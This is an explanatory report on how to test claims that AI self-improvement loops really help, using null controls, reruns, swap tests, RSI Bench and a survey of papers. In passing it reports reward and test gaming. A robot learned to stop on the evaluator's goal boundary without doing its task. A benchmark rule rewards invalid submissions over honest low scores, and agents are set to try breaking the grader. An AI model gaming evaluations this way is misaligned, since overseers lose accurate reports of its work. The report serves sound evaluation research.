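Self-training changes a model's weights by training it on its own answers. To measure how much results change without such training, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained versions and recorded which problems each version gained or lost. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and forget 9. Most such changes occurred because the server processed several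 requests together. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

One measure of new ability counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. By this measure, an untrained model "gained" 7 of 25 competition problems when it was evaluated a second time. Each gain came from a single lucky answer, so requiring two correct answers would remove all seven. However, when Xu and colleagues compared all 110 ordered pairs of eleven evaluations of the untrained model, this stricter measure still reported false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems. One form of self-training scored 4.8%, which is indistinguishable from the result without training.

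The extra evaluations took no additional work, because every training run began with a test of the untrained model. The shop also scores its original prompt at the start of each loop, so it could collect these scores over several reruns. In Xu and colleagues' data, four evaluations were too few for a stable estimate of the null, but nine were enough.

Xu and colleagues replaced the measure with a statistical test that compares each problem's results after training with the pooled results of all eleven evaluations. The test showed no gains when they applied it to the untrained model. It detected gains from training on a stronger model's answers, which they had expected to work. That training improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, depending on the training run, while self-training improved results on at most two. On the ten problems that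 the untrained model never solved, the difference between the methods was not significant.

A system's average score can also rise while it loses abilities. One form of self-training raised a model's accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 problems, but the model no longer reliably solved 106 that it had solved before. The untrained control typically lost 8. Xu and colleagues chose problems of borderline difficulty for this set, so losses on an ordinary set would probably be smaller. The shop could check for such losses by listing the kinds of ticket on which its last prompt does worse than its first.

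### Gains that accumulate over rounds

To show that gains build up, the shop could save its prompt after rounds 5, 10, 15 and 20 and score all four on the 250 sealed tickets. It should choose these rounds in advance and score the prompts only after the loop has finished. With one run per ticket, the test can reliably detect a total gain of about 9 points, but it would miss gains of 2 or 3 points between one saved prompt and the next. The shop might therefore be able to show that the loop helped overall, but not that the later rounds added to the gain.

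A rising selection score does not by itself show self-improvement. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system for interpreting heart recordings. Its error rate on its feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, the successive gains were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and three benchmarks got worse in the last round. In a robotics project, a loop accepted a change only after the change had passed several tests, including one on a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the evaluator used to decide whether it had reached its goal.

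The feedback can even improve while the system breaks down. In one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the reward depended on whether an answer matched the model's majority answer. Between two rounds, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

### Gains that recur when the loop is rerun

Testing the shop's final prompt five times shows how much that prompt's results vary. To learn whether the loop works reliably, the shop has to rerun the whole loop from the original prompt.

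Rerunning a method can change whether it appears to help at all. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers in three separate runs with different random seeds. Accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points on one set of problems, and by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 on another. A developer who ran the method only once could have reported either an improvement or a failure. Training on a stronger model's answers raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points in all three runs.

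Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write notes after each task and use them on later ones. They tested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three web-browsing benchmarks and ran every experiment three times. The standard deviation between runs was higher than for an agent without memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks involving the software-development site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, so the consistent direction across the benchmarks is better evidence than any single figure.

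An early accident can affect the rest of a run because the agent reuses its notes. In some runs, a map website failed to load, and the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path between two points on a globe. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent later used the formula instead of the website's route finder.

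The order of the tasks mattered even more. The usual order of the WebArena benchmark begins with easy tasks. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks and under 40% of those after the 150th. In this order, ReasoningBank raised average success from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.23). In two shuffled orders, it lowered success by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The agent had learned the true result of every task, so a faulty judge does not explain the loss.

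Ye and colleagues found that many notes recommended actions the agent could not take, such as calling an API in an environment that allowed only browsing. When they gave the model that writes the notes more information about the tasks and the environment, the agent's success rate in one shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory. A developer whose agent learns as it works should therefore shuffle the tasks between reruns, unless users will send the easy ones first.

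Two successful reruns are weak evidence of reliability. A loop that helps only half the time has a 25% chance of succeeding twice in a row and a 3% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The shop should also decide in advance whether it wants to estimate the average gain or the chance of any gain. If it reruns the loop five times and reports only the best final prompt, the winner's curse returns, even if every test ticket was new. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system whose developers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

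### The swap test for a better improvement procedure

Some loops also revise the procedure that proposes changes. Suppose the shop lets the proposer rewrite its own instructions, and the logged gain is 10 points in the first five rounds but 1 point in the last five. The proposer may have become worse, or the agent's prompt may have had few faults left to fix.

A swap test separates these explanations by giving both procedures the same starting point:

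1. The shop makes two identical copies of one agent prompt.
2. The original proposer improves one copy and the revised proposer improves the other, with the same tickets and the same number of candidates, runs and model calls.
3. The shop tests both resulting prompts on unused tickets.

Starting two proposers from prompts with equal scores does not ensure a fair comparison. Prompts A and B might both pass 60% of tickets, but if B has one obvious fault, any proposer might gain 1 point from A and 8 from B. If the original proposer worked on A and the revised one on B, the revised proposer would look 7 points better even though the two were equally good. Chen and colleagues prove that if every version of a system always comes with its own improvement procedure, no number of ordinary runs can separate the effect of the version from the effect of the procedure.

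The revised proposer must also not contain parts of the solution. If its new instructions say "tell the agent to check the order date", it will beat the original proposer on the shop's old prompt because its instructions already contain that fix. A fairer test would start from a prompt for a different job, such as handling orders from other businesses, and use tickets that neither proposer has seen. Chen and colleagues declined to count one published comparison, involving the system SwarmRSI, as a swap test because the later procedure had inherited pieces of earlier solutions.

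A weaker comparison is to run the loop once with a procedure that can change and once with a fixed one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. This shows whether allowing changes helps over a whole run. But the two runs produce different systems along the way, so the comparison does not show that the later procedure would beat the earlier one if both started from the same system.

Published swap tests have given mixed results. MetaRSI improved two copies of one system, one with the original procedure and one with the updated procedure, and the copies gained 4.9 and 7.2 points respectively. In STOP, a program that improves code-improving programs, the later procedure was better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² compared an evolved agent with a human-designed one as improvers, with three runs each. It reported final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 and described the result as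 inconclusive.

Comparing two procedures with three runs of each could miss a large difference. If the gain from a loop has a standard deviation of 3 points between reruns, about the spread Xu and colleagues saw with majority-answer training, three runs of each procedure could reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points or more. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 16 runs of each, or 32 in total. The shop's planned loop uses 12,000 agent runs to score its candidates, so 32 runs at that size would take 384,000 agent runs.

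### Gains that compound

Self-improvement compounds if each generation of the procedure improves on the last by a growing amount. Suppose four successive proposers start from the same prompt on the same budget and gain 3, 5, 8 and 12 points. The last three beat their predecessors by 2, 3 and 4 points, which supports a claim of compounding over these generations. Gains of 3, 5, 6 and 6.5 points would still show that the procedure was improving, but with diminishing returns. The developer also has to report the total cost, because a growing advantage may come from spending more on each new generation.

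### Hidden-test scoring in RSI Bench

RSI Bench, which the company Scale AI published in December 2026, measures how well language-model agents can improve parts of the process that builds language models. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports that about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. The agent receives a working baseline and a validation script that it can run any number of times. It has up to 12 hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent. The graders then copy only the agent's submission into a clean environment and score it on a test that the agent never sees.

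The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the submission closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the submission solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of 89 points, or 71%. Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task, and the benchmark averages the attempts instead of taking the best. GPT-6.2 Astra closed the most, averaging 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

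The organisers also test the scoring by rerunning each baseline to measure the spread in its scores, confirming that an unchanged submission counts as invalid, and having agents try to break the grader. One rule still creates a poor incentive, because an invalid submission scores 0 while an honest attempt that ends below the baseline gets a negative score. An agent that expects to fall below the baseline therefore scores higher by submitting something invalid.

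Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, assuming it requires at least proficiency at tasks like these. The low scores only partly support this, because a perfect result is not always achievable and reviewers admit only tasks that are still hard for leading models. The benchmark resembles a swap test in that every model starts from the same baseline with the same computing budget, but it compares finished models from different companies rather than earlier and later stages of one loop. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, but this does not show that the older model made the newer one better at research.

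### How often studies report this evidence

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. Of 173 papers, 114 ran an improvement loop and reported results, and 90 of these described their own system as recursive self-improvement. A language-model assistant read each paper and proposed codes for its claims and how it tested them. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, 29 of which stayed in the survey. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements between the two without knowing which codes came from the person, and sided with the person in 174.

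The table gives the shares for the 90 papers and for the human-checked sample, which includes seven papers that mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the first two sets of codes agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the paper reports | 90 papers | Human-checked sample, 29 papers | Agreement |
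|---|---|---|---|
| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% | 0.36 |
| Tests at several rounds | 43% | 45% | 0.57 |
| Two or more reruns of the loop, each tested | 22% | 14% | 0.87 |
| Baseline with an equal budget | 37% | 34% | 0.25 |
| Null control | 19% | 28% | 0.33 |
| Claims wider than the setting tested | 30% | 55% | 0.12 |

The finding that reruns are rare is the most reliable of these, because both coders nearly always agreed on it and the human-checked figure is even lower. The 60% figure for unused test tasks is probably too high. The coders often disagreed about it, and the share was 64% among the 85 papers outside the sample, where most of the codes still come from the assistant. The coders agreed little more than they would have by chance on whether a paper's claims went beyond its experiments, so neither 30% nor 55% is a firm estimate.

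Papers often report evidence that doesn't match the claim they make. Of 45 papers that claimed accumulating gains, 27 tested their systems at several rounds, and 14 reported neither such tests nor tests of reruns. Of 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, and the new method did better in 22 of these. But only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with equal budgets. These figures are more reliable than most of the others because a separate coder checked every paper with such a claim and agreed with the existing codes on the type of comparison 81% of the time.

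A search for one phrase misses similar work that goes by other names, so Chen and colleagues also coded 20 well-known systems selected by another survey. Nine of the systems were tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and five were tested across reruns of the loop. Papers on eight of them claimed a better improvement procedure, but only STOP had been given a swap test.
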